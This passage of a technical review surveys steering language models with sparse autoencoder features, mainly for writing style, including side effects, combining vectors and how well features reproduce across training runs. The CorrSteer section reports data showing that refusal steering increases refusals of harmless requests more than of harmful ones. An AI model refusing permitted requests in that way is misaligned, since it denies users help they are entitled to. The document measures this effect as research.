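The experimenters then tried clamping the feature instead of adding its direction, and the model mentioned the tower more often without becoming less fluent. They suggest that clamping might overcome other features that work against the one being steered, but they did not test this. AxBench had found that adding the direction worked better for Gemma models, so neither method is clearly better in general. The experimenters also reduced repetition by penalising tokens the model had already used and by sampling less randomly.

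Steering with more features helped much less than the researchers expected. They found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower across seven layers, steered with two or eight at once, and searched automatically for the best combination of strengths. The overall score rose only slightly, and the model mentioned the tower a little less. The features may all have represented the same thing, or the search may have missed a better combination because the scores were so noisy.

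Sets of features may still be useful for style. The ten features for informal register each fired on a different selection of slang, whereas eight features for one landmark could easily be redundant. The experiment covers one concept in one model, so it is better evidence of what difficulties steering can have than of how large they usually are.

### Choosing features automatically

*CorrSteer* (2025) describes a method that chooses both the features and their strengths from the model's own answers. The model first answers a set of questions, and software marks each answer as a success or a failure. For feature i, let zᵢ be its highest activation on any token of an answer, and let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The method calculates the correlation between them:

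rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) Var(y))

It then picks the feature with the highest correlation, either overall or at each layer. The strength cᵢ is the average of zᵢ over the successful answers, which keeps the feature close to its normal range of activation. During generation, steering adds cᵢdᵢ to the residual stream at each layer with a chosen feature.

With one feature per layer, this raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B on MMLU from 52.21% to 55.48%. Fine-tuning reached 55.75%, but it changed far more answers along the way:

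| | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 879 | 2,724 |
| Share of those that went from right to wrong | 21% | 41% |
| Right answers lost (calculated) | about 185 | about 1,100 |

SAE steering nearly matched fine-tuning here while disturbing much less of what the model already did well. Tidier formatting does not fully explain the gain, because accuracy was still 55.12% when the researchers removed the features for format and structure and kept only those for meaning.

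Steering with random features, or with features chosen after shuffling the success and failure labels, reduced accuracy to about 6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. Steering with features that correlated with failure either made no difference or severely reduced accuracy.

Steering was less successful for refusal. The researchers multiplied the default strengths by different amounts and measured refusals of harmful requests with HarmBench and of harmless requests with XSTest.

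| Multiple of default strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Gap, in percentage points | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 44.0 | 52.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.4% | 5.3% | 46.1 | 52.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 45.2 | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 38.5 | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 23.7 | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 1.0 | 49.9% |

In *CorrSteer*, the default steering strength increased refusals of harmless requests more than refusals of harmful ones overall. A quarter of that strength gave the widest gap between the two refusal rates. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar result in Phi-3 Mini, where stronger steering produced more refusals but did not make the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. *CorrSteer* nevertheless describes its steered model as discriminating between requests, and in some categories, such as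 historical events, the model refused no harmless prompts.

Nobody appears to have used this method for style, but it could be adapted. Unsteered models already use a mixture of spellings, so software could score answers by their share of British spellings instead of marking them right or wrong. The search would then look at features active while the model writes British spellings, rather than while it reads them. The method doesn't need matched pairs of texts, but it needs many scored answers. On the original tasks, the results levelled off at about 4,000 scored answers.

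### Steering with the model's own neurons

Training an SAE may not be necessary for steering. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its vector, the MLP's output is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, with wᵢ in place of dᵢ. A researcher can therefore steer by adding a multiple of wᵢ, which is already in the model's weights.

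In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project in Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons chosen without labelled examples could steer open models and detect harmful text. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages on which each neuron fired most strongly, an automatic description of it, and a reading of its output vector through the Jacobian lens. Shone and Dunlap report that the chosen neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

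These tests concern safety rather than style. The result is still surprising, since researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons respond to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that what a neuron adds is often clearer than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

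Researchers disagree about how well a model's behaviour can be understood through its neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons it examined had one main function. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Behaviour on a given token may therefore be harder to trace through neurons in larger models, even if one neuron can still supply a useful steering direction.

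Steering with neurons worked poorly in the experiments on Arabic dialects, but Elozeiri and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations instead of adding their output vectors. Multiplying has almost no effect when a neuron's activation is near zero, which could be why the method failed when the prompt was in Modern Standard Arabic. Adding the output vectors would push the model towards the dialect whatever the prompt, but it might still not be enough, since the selected neurons covered only a small part of the dialect direction.

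### What a feature offers that a prompt does not

An SAE can reveal properties that nobody was looking for, without any labelled examples, whereas people can only write prompts for properties they have already thought of. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, because researchers must choose a concept before they can use the supervised methods in the benchmark.

Researchers at Anthropic typically start from a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look at which features were active. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two problems with this: even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, and many of the features concern syntax or the exact words used.

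Der, Kamath and Thompson address this problem by averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature of the new SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. An LLM judge preferred the new features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The new features were worse at picking out a particular turn from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, which often capture specific phrases. The method should suit tone, which is spread over a whole answer, but they did not test it on style.

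Steering also lets a developer set a feature's strength on a numerical scale, whereas a prompt can request "slightly more formal" English but not exactly 20% more. In the formality and refusal experiments, the output changed gradually over part of this scale. But the scale isn't reliable. Useful strengths varied between prompts in the Eiffel Tower experiment, and Hewitt showed that a specially trained vector can steer towards different tasks at different strengths. A developer would have to test each feature at several strengths and on many kinds of prompt before relying on the numbers.

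Steering can also take less computation. Once researchers have chosen a feature, they can discard the rest of the SAE and add one stored vector to the activations at the chosen layer, which for Qwen3-8B means 4,096 additions per token. Clamping takes slightly more computation because it needs the feature's current value. Finding that value requires only the feature's own row of the encoder in a JumpReLU SAE, but a TopK SAE has to compute the values of all the features to find the largest.

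How much time steering saves depends on the length of the prompt it replaces. Steering was about 50% faster than prompting with 20 example translations, but an instruction like "use British spelling" adds only a few tokens, so replacing it would save almost no time. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which users of ordinary chat services don't have.

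## Does changing one style leave the rest of the answer unchanged?

Changing one style usually changes other parts of the answer too, judging by experiments with prompts. Asking a chatbot to be friendly also tends to make it sound less professional, and attempts to correct this with steering have made it less friendly. The evidence on SAE features is narrower. Researchers can design steering vectors to have fewer side effects, but they have tested them mainly on topics and emotions. Features for a whole language can make a model keep writing after it has finished its answer.

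### Side effects of asking for a style

*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how 13 styles affect one another. The main experiment changed only the prompt, so the results show which styles go together in a model's writing but not what happens when someone turns up an SAE feature.

The style words came from 125 papers on conversational agents and included "friendly", "professional", "expert" and "curious". Eight models replied to 100 everyday remarks and 100 requests for help with a task, with and without an instruction to adopt one of the styles. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then compared each styled reply with the neutral reply to the same message and chose the one that showed a given style more strongly. If the instruction had no effect on that style, GPT-OSS-120B should choose the styled reply about 50% of the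 time.

A longer reply can seem more informative just because it contains more, so the researchers held length roughly constant. They collected five neutral replies to each message, averaged their lengths, and asked for about that many words in all later replies. They therefore left out "concise", "detailed" and "short", although these words were also common in the papers.

In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness lowered judged professionalism in at least seven of the eight models. This was the highest-ranked side effect in six of them. In the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, the friendly reply won 37.6% of comparisons on professionalism. With Qwen3.5-27B, the friendly reply won 95% of comparisons on friendliness but only 9% on professionalism.

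Side effects were common. On average, 59.1% of the 156 pairings of a requested style with a different judged style moved at least 10 percentage points away from 50%. This share ranged from 28.2% to 78.2% across models and kinds of conversation. A developer might welcome some of these shifts, such as a friendly reply that also sounds more polite. But similarity in meaning between the two style words explained only 12.9% of the variation on average, so the words are a poor guide to what else will change.

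The effect of one style on another can also reverse when the two are swapped. In everyday conversation, asking for helpful replies made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing replies made them less helpful.

These results rely on one model's judgements. A second model, GPT-5.5, gave the same judgement on 76% of individual comparisons, and the two models' averages for each pair of styles had a correlation of 0.979. Cho and colleagues did not check the judgements against human ratings, so both models could differ from people in the same way when judging what sounds professional.

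### Steering as a repair

Cho and colleagues then picked one side effect for each model and kind of conversation and tried to reverse it. For example, if friendliness had lowered professionalism, they kept the instruction to be friendly and added a steering vector for professionalism. The steering vectors were difference-in-means vectors, not SAE features. They compared steering with a prompt that named both styles, supervised fine-tuning on good replies, and DPO, which fine-tunes a model to prefer one reply over another.

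The table covers the six open models in two kinds of conversation, for 12 combinations. The prompting figures are calculated from the published win rates because Cho and colleagues' prompting average also includes two models they could not steer.

| Method | Side effect reversed by | Intended style reduced by | Side effect fully reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming both styles | 32 points | 17 points | 12 of 12 |
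| Steering | 19 points | 22 points | 6 of 12 |
| DPO | 30 points | 27 points | 6 of 12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27 points | 22 points | 10 of 12 |

On average, steering reduced the intended style more than it restored the other one. With Qwen3.5-27B, it raised the win rate for professionalism from 9% to 41%, still below the neutral level, and lowered the win rate for friendliness from 95% to 73%.

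The experiment may understate what steering can do. For each vector, the researchers chose the layer where it produced its own style most strongly, without checking whether the intended style remained. They also added each vector at its original length instead of trying several strengths. A search that scored both styles together might have found a better compromise.

### When styles come in bundles

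Cho and colleagues suggest that models express a style through a bundle of words and habits, some of which affect other styles too. In the Gemma 4 E4B replies they examined, the friendly ones added words like "wonderful" and "lovely", offers of help and follow-up questions. In 62% of pairs, only the friendly reply had an exclamation mark. The share was 67% among pairs where the judge found the friendly reply less professional, and 29% among the others.

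Similarly, expert replies were less efficient because they added caveats, alternatives and risks. The effect was weakest on tasks that left little room for additions, such as answering a question about a passage.

Styles also occur together in human writing, so an SAE trained on it could learn a bundle of them as one feature. Suppose warmth and informality have perpendicular directions of length one, and a text contains one unit of each. Two separate features would each have a value of 1 and together incur an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them could rebuild the same activation with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The merged feature's penalty is therefore about 30% smaller whenever the two properties appear in equal amounts. Training favors separate features only if the data includes enough texts that have one property without the other, such as letters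 of condolence, which are warm but formal.

A feature that merges warmth and informality could pass the coverage and control tests, and "friendly" would be an accurate label for it. It would still fail the selectivity test for anyone who wanted warmth without informality. So a feature can match a style as people understand it without giving separate control over the style's parts.

This kind of failure could happen because the SAE merged directions that the model keeps separate, or because the model itself doesn't separate them. As with British spelling, steering with a difference-in-means vector would help distinguish these causes. Here, the vector would be made from warm and cold versions of formal letters.

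Models can separate some styles that tend to change together if the prompt asks them to. When Cho and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only to be friendly, its replies beat neutral ones 70% of the time on friendliness but 36% on professionalism. When they asked it to be both friendly and professional, the figures were 83% and 81%. This model could therefore be friendly without becoming less professional, but it didn't do so by default.

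Other changes occur together because they are part of the same style. For example, an answer can't become much more formal and keep its slang. A fair test of selectivity should therefore state in advance which changes count as part of the style and which count as side effects.

A steering vector can pick up the topic of the examples used to build it, along with their style. Gerlach (2026), in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, made a difference-in-means vector for positive tone from restaurant reviews and used it to steer Gemma 2 9B. The steered model also mentioned food in unrelated answers. In a letter to the writer's parents, it thanked them for home-cooked meals, and it began a description of a colour as a person with the smell of fresh bread.

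Gerlach then built a second vector from SAE features, using a language model to reject any feature that seemed to concern food or restaurants. With this vector, the letter and the description stayed positive and no longer mentioned food. But many of the remaining features promoted forms of "recommend", another trace of the reviews, and an answer about the meaning of life said that everyone's definition of "highly recommend" is different. These examples show that inspecting features can expose and reduce a side effect, but Gerlach does not report how often it does.

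### SAE-TS: choosing a vector by its effects

Gerlach's method requires someone to specify which side effect to avoid. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) had already tried a more general approach, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. It measures the effects of many steering vectors on the text a model writes, then uses the measurements to design a vector with the intended effect.

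To measure the effect of a vector, the researchers generated many short texts with and without steering. They ran both sets of texts back through the model and recorded the SAE's feature values. The effect is a list with one number for each feature:

y = (average feature values on steered text) − (average feature values on unsteered text)

These measurements show that a feature's label can be misleading. One feature in Gemma 2 2B fired on month names that followed a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its direction made the model write the digits of years, which often come next in a date. The feature that changed most has no clear meaning and fires on 45% of tokens.

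The researchers measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, which they took from the decoder of a larger SAE. They set the strength of each one so that it disturbed the model by a similar amount, then trained a linear formula to predict the effects of a steering vector x:

ŷ = xM + b

M is a table of learned weights with one column for each feature. Column M_j is the direction that most increases feature j for a given length of vector. The offset b is the part of the prediction that stays the same whatever the direction, so it captures effects common to steering in general. To target feature j, SAE-TS uses

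s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

and scales s to length one. The first term raises the target feature, and the second pushes against the common side effects.

Chalnev and colleagues tested the method on nine goals by having the base version of Gemma 2 2B continue the words "I think". A language model rated each continuation for the intended behaviour and coherence, and the score is the product of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the best score at any steering strength for five of the goals, but the averages cover all nine.

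| Goal | Difference-in-means vector | SAE feature | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Wedding | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Anger | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| French | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Praise | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average of all nine | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

SAE-TS scored highest on seven goals, and its average was almost three times that of the SAE features. The two exceptions were French and praise, which are among the goals closest to style. The score doesn't measure selectivity directly, because a text could be coherent and still contain something unwanted. For example, at very high strengths, the vector for London produced text only about fashion shows and art exhibitions there.

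The SAE-TS formula also can't, by itself, separate styles that change together. Suppose steering vectors have only two numbers, the columns for friendliness and informality are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), and b is zero. SAE-TS would steer along (0.8, 0.6), which raises friendliness by 1 and informality by 0.8. To leave informality unchanged, it would have to steer along (0, 1), which raises friendliness by only 0.6 at the same strength, so raising it by 1 would take a strength of about 1.7.

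Separating the two styles requires a stronger vector as their columns become more alike. If the columns' cosine similarity were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the vector would need about 3.2 times the original strength. Strong steering tends to damage text, so closely linked styles might be impossible to separate in practice even if their directions differ slightly.

### What followed SAE-TS

In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended SAE-TS from one target feature to many. Their method, FGAA, finds the features that differ most between texts with and without a property, then uses the SAE-TS predictor to design a vector that changes all of them. They scored FGAA on the same nine goals.

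| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| SAE-TS | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | 0.470 | 0.398 |

FGAA was better than SAE-TS at both French and praise in both models, which fits the idea that such properties need several features. But FGAA discards any feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens, because very common features tend to dominate the comparison, and this could remove features that matter for style. A feature for formal language might well fire on more than 1% of tokens, and FGAA would also discard the feature for British culture in Gemma 2 9B, which fires on 2.3%.

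Strong steering made the model less accurate on knowledge questions, even when the steering was better targeted. Soo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on MMLU while steering it with vectors for three of the goals. With every method, accuracy stayed close to normal up to a steering strength of about 50 and dropped sharply between 50 and 150.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, divides later work into methods that learn how steering vectors affect features in general, as SAE-TS does, and methods that build a direction for one task from examples. Morise's own method belongs to the second group and includes a limit on side effects. It compares how often each feature fires in two collections of text. If feature i fires with probabilities p and q, the difference is

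jᵢ = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This value is zero when the feature fires equally often in both collections. The method picks features that should bring the steered text closer to the target collection and rejects those that would move it too far from a reference collection.

Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B to ask one of seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. For four of the seven, more than 90% of the questions were of the intended kind at the best steering strength. Stronger steering made the questions less fluent. The reference collection in this test contained questions rather than ordinary prose, so the results don't show whether the method leaves a model's general writing unchanged.

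Researchers can also try to avoid features that are likely to have side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured whether each feature had a consistent effect across contexts and how much it disturbed other features in a later layer. Statistics available before steering, such as how closely neighbouring features crowd a feature's direction, partly predicted both.

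The statistics that were useful for choosing features differed between models. The chosen features were less disruptive in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, but more consistent only in GPT-2 small. Duan measured changes inside the model rather than in finished answers. His method could shorten a list of candidate style features, but someone would still have to read what the model writes when steered with them.

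How the autoencoder is trained also affects how much the rest of the answer changes. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* compared an SAE with an otherwise identical autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty. It reports that the autoencoder without the penalty caused up to 4.9 times as much drift in properties that were not being steered.

### The cost of steering the language of an answer

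Zwirner, Hu and colleagues measured what else changes when an SAE feature sets the language of an answer (*Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, EACL student workshop, 2026). They used base models and single features for German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese.

Their first task was to translate English sentences. The comparison prompt named the target language, but the steering prompt didn't. The table shows averages over the five languages, calculated from the published results.

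| Model | Right language, prompt | Right language, SAE feature | BLEU, prompt | BLEU, SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 96% | 30.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 91% | 34.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 91% | 30.7 | 14.8 |

The features controlled the language nearly as well as the prompt, but BLEU fell by half or more. Steering 50% more strongly did not reduce it further. Zwirner and colleagues read individual outputs and concluded that most of the translations were correct but that the steered models then failed to stop. One German translation continued with an invented English sentence, and a French one ended in a long string of the digit 2. The main side effect was therefore extra length, which a test of meaning alone could have missed.

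In the second task, Llama 3.1 8B read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. Each language had 100 questions. An answer counted towards the overall score only if it was correct and in the right language.

| Language | Method | In the right language | Correct, among those | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Prompt | 36% | 75% | 27% |
| German | SAE feature | 38% | 71% | 27% |
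| German | Both | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Spanish | Prompt | 29% | 62% | 18% |
| Spanish | SAE feature | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 67% | 64% |
| Chinese | Prompt | 20% | 65% | 13% |
| Chinese | SAE feature | 82% | 58% | 46% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 57% | 55% |

Among answers in the right language, steering alone produced correct ones 4 to 7 percentage points less often than the prompt did. This difference is small and uncertain, since only 20 of the prompted Chinese answers were in Chinese. The table also has no figures for the model answering in English, so we can't use it to measure the full drop in accuracy from changing language.

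Combining the feature with the prompt worked best overall in all three languages. The same approach might work for style, where a developer could ask for British spelling in the prompt and use a feature to make the model more consistent. However, the researchers reported the best of several features for each language. They also tested a base model, which follows instructions less well than a chat model, so prompting alone might do better in a chatbot.

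The side effects seem to depend on what researchers steer and how strongly. Steering refusal in Phi-3 Mini lowered its benchmark scores much more, and an adapter trained on preferences wiped out Gemma 2 9B's mathematical ability. Kialy and colleagues found that steering towards an informal register also switched some completions to English.

### Combining style features

A developer might want an answer to be warm, concise and in British English. The obvious method is to add a direction for each property, assuming that their effects also add up. In a note of November 2026, Hewitt tested this assumption and a related one, that a longer vector means more of the same property. Both follow from the linear representation hypothesis, under which feedback in an informal style should be the sum of a direction for feedback and a direction for informal style.

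His trained vectors broke both rules. One vector steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two others worked when used separately, but adding them together steered the model towards an unrelated task.

Such results are possible because the layers after the steering point don't treat vectors linearly. Let g be some measure of the output, such as the log-odds of "colour" against "color". For small changes, adding direction d₁ at strength α and d₂ at strength β gives roughly

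g(x + αd₁ + βd₂) ≈ g(x) + αa₁ + βa₂ + α²c₁ + β²c₂ + αβk

Here a₁, a₂, c₁, c₂ and k are constants that depend on the model, the current activation and the two directions. The last term is zero if either strength is zero, so testing the features one at a time can't reveal it. Halving both strengths would halve the terms in a₁ and a₂ but cut the last term to a quarter. Combinations should therefore be more predictable at low strengths, although Hewitt's vectors show that the model can behave in much more complicated ways than this approximation describes.

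One objection is that Hewitt designed his vectors to misbehave, and an SAE's directions might be more natural. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to think they are, and that trained vectors steer better than difference-in-means ones. He also accepts that some directions may behave linearly, and style features could be among them.

Ordinary steering vectors give mixed results. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that vectors for language and for conciseness are nearly at right angles and can be added together without one overwriting the other. This is the most encouraging result for combining styles, though the vectors did not come from an SAE.

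*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that applying two vectors at once weakened the intended traits by at least 15% with every method tried, and that one trait often dominated. One possible reason is that the vectors differ in length. *ORBIT* (2026) shows that the lengths of vectors for different traits vary considerably from layer to layer, so the longest can dominate the sum. But length can't be the whole explanation, because one trait seemed to dominate even more when the researchers scaled the vectors to the same length.

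Vectors at right angles to each other don't necessarily have separate effects either. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared two ways of making vectors for an author's style. The two kinds of vector were almost at right angles, with average cosine similarities between −0.03 and −0.05, yet steering with either kind imitated the style about equally well. Two style features could therefore be nearly at right angles and still change the same things in the model's answers.

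The only reliable check is to test the features together, but the number of tests grows quickly. Three features at five strengths each take 15 tests separately and 125 in combination, and each test needs many prompts. Starting with low strengths and asking for one of the styles in the prompt, instead of steering it with a feature, would reduce the work.

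## Does the same feature turn up again and behave the same way?

The same feature often doesn't turn up again or behave the same way. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can share fewer than half of their features, and one feature can have different effects when steered at different strengths. Features that fire often are the most likely to reappear. No published study seems to have measured how repeatable style features are, although a few of the known examples concern formal language, voice and layout.

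### How a feature for formality can split

A small SAE might have one feature for formal writing, while a larger SAE trained on the same activations has separate features for legal and academic prose and none for formal writing in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues saw it happen to the "San Francisco" feature, which split into eleven narrower ones.

In absorption, described earlier, the general feature still exists but fails to fire on some of the text it should cover. A feature for formal writing, for example, might stay off on contracts because a legal feature fires instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that optimizing for sparsity encourages absorption when the narrower concept never occurs without the broader one.

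Let F be a direction for formality and L one for legal language, at right angles and each of length one, and suppose that a contract's activation is F + L. Let δ be the share of the formality that the legal feature has absorbed:

- The formal feature has the value 1 − δ and the direction F.
- The legal feature has the value 1 and the direction L + δF.

These add up to F + L whatever δ is, so the copy is always perfect. The L1 penalty, however, is

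λ[(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)]

which falls steadily from 2λ with no absorption to about 1.41λ with full absorption. Training therefore pushes the formal feature to switch off on contracts.

This also affects steering. Clamping the formal feature to zero would not change how formal a contract is, because the feature is already at zero there. Turning up the legal feature would make a text more formal, but it would probably add legal vocabulary too.

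### Two training runs, two sets of features

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

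By this definition, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs turned up counterparts for more features, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

One of the features without a counterpart concerned formal language. In the first run, it fired on "the" and other words common in disclaimers, licences and court documents, and its automatic description had a detection score of 0.91. The feature matched with it in the second run fired on punctuation and short linking words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.27. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair because the first description was good and the second was poor, so we can't infer from it how often formal features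 fail to reappear. But someone who had only the second SAE might have wrongly concluded that the model had no direction for formal language.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a standard test of an SAE, and that good training can achieve it. Their measure pairs the features in a similar way and then averages the similarities:

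consistency = (1/n) Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

Here n is the number of pairs, and d′ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i's partner. The best TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80.

These results conflict less than they seem to. An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features are shared. Song and colleagues also used smaller SAEs, trained them on the residual stream and selected the settings that gave the highest consistency. The two groups do disagree about design. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones.

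Song and colleagues also broke their result down by how often the features fired:

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average similarity to partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A feature for formal register would probably fire often, which favours it. A feature for a rare dialect would be near the top of the table. Features with similar directions also had similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions 8.3 out of 10 when the cosine between the directions was above 0.58, and 1.7 when the cosine was below about 0.11.

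### Surface patterns are the least stable

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. But most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none, and the first group was larger.

The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they fire.

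This is discouraging for spelling and layout. A feature for "-our" is a feature for a fragment of a word, so it may be one of those that appear in some runs and not others. Spelling should be easy to steer because it is visible in single tokens, but that could also make its features harder to find again in another run. However, Gerasimov and colleagues did not test spelling variants, and British spellings may be common enough for their features to be stable.

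Taken together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. A group of spelling features might therefore be repeatable even if no single feature in it is. A difference-in-means vector avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on an SAE.

Features with similar directions in two SAEs may not have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studied the vision model DINOv2, recommends comparing the effects of matched features on the output as well as their directions. For a style feature, this would mean repeating the steering experiment with the matching feature from another run.

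*Aligned Training* (2026) reports a training method that improves agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. It attributes the apparent stability of an earlier design, the archetypal SAE, to starting the SAEs from the same weights. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for all of Gemma Scope, so a feature that appears in several of its SAEs is also weaker evidence of repeatability than it looks.

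### The case that larger SAEs recover the same features

Peng and colleagues reject the view that features are inherently unstable. They assume that a model really does build its representations from a fixed list of basic features, using only a few at a time. They then prove that SAEs of increasing size recover more and more of this list, starting with the most common features. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is present, with the features numbered from most to least common, and let M be the length of the full list. An SAE with m features is guaranteed to recover feature i if

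pᵢ ≥ C(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

where C is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of everything too rare to fit. It shrinks as the SAE grows, so more features pass the threshold.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

| Prediction | Result |
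|---|---|
| Many features of a small SAE appear in every larger one | 73% and 69% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes |
| SAEs trained on different texts share features | 26% to 59% of directions matched |
| Large enough SAEs contain both broad features and the narrower ones within them | For letters, places and species, average recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes |

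Principal component analysis, an older way of finding the main directions in data, typically matched only 1% of directions on the second test. This makes the amount of sharing impressive, given that the training texts differed.

The third prediction implies that a broad feature lost through splitting should eventually return. Peng and colleagues explain this by how many features the SAE can spare for a family of related concepts. For formal writing, it would work like this:

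| Features available | What the SAE learns | Does one feature fire on all formal text? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Formality, mixed with a little law and academic writing | Yes |
| Two | Formality plus law; formality plus academic writing | No |
| Three | Formality; law; academic writing | Yes |

They observed this pattern with features for the letter "a". The table shows how often the broad feature fired on inputs with four different openings.

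| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The gap in the middle disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per text as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore come mainly from forcing the SAE to use too few features at once. This suggests trying a less sparse SAE, as well as a larger one, when looking for a formality feature.

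Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their features, which seems to suggest the opposite. Both results can be true, because a larger SAE may recover more of the common features while also adding many rare ones that vary between runs. The number of shared features would then rise while their proportion fell. The theory's guarantee covers only a fraction of an SAE's features, and that fraction shrinks as the SAE grows.

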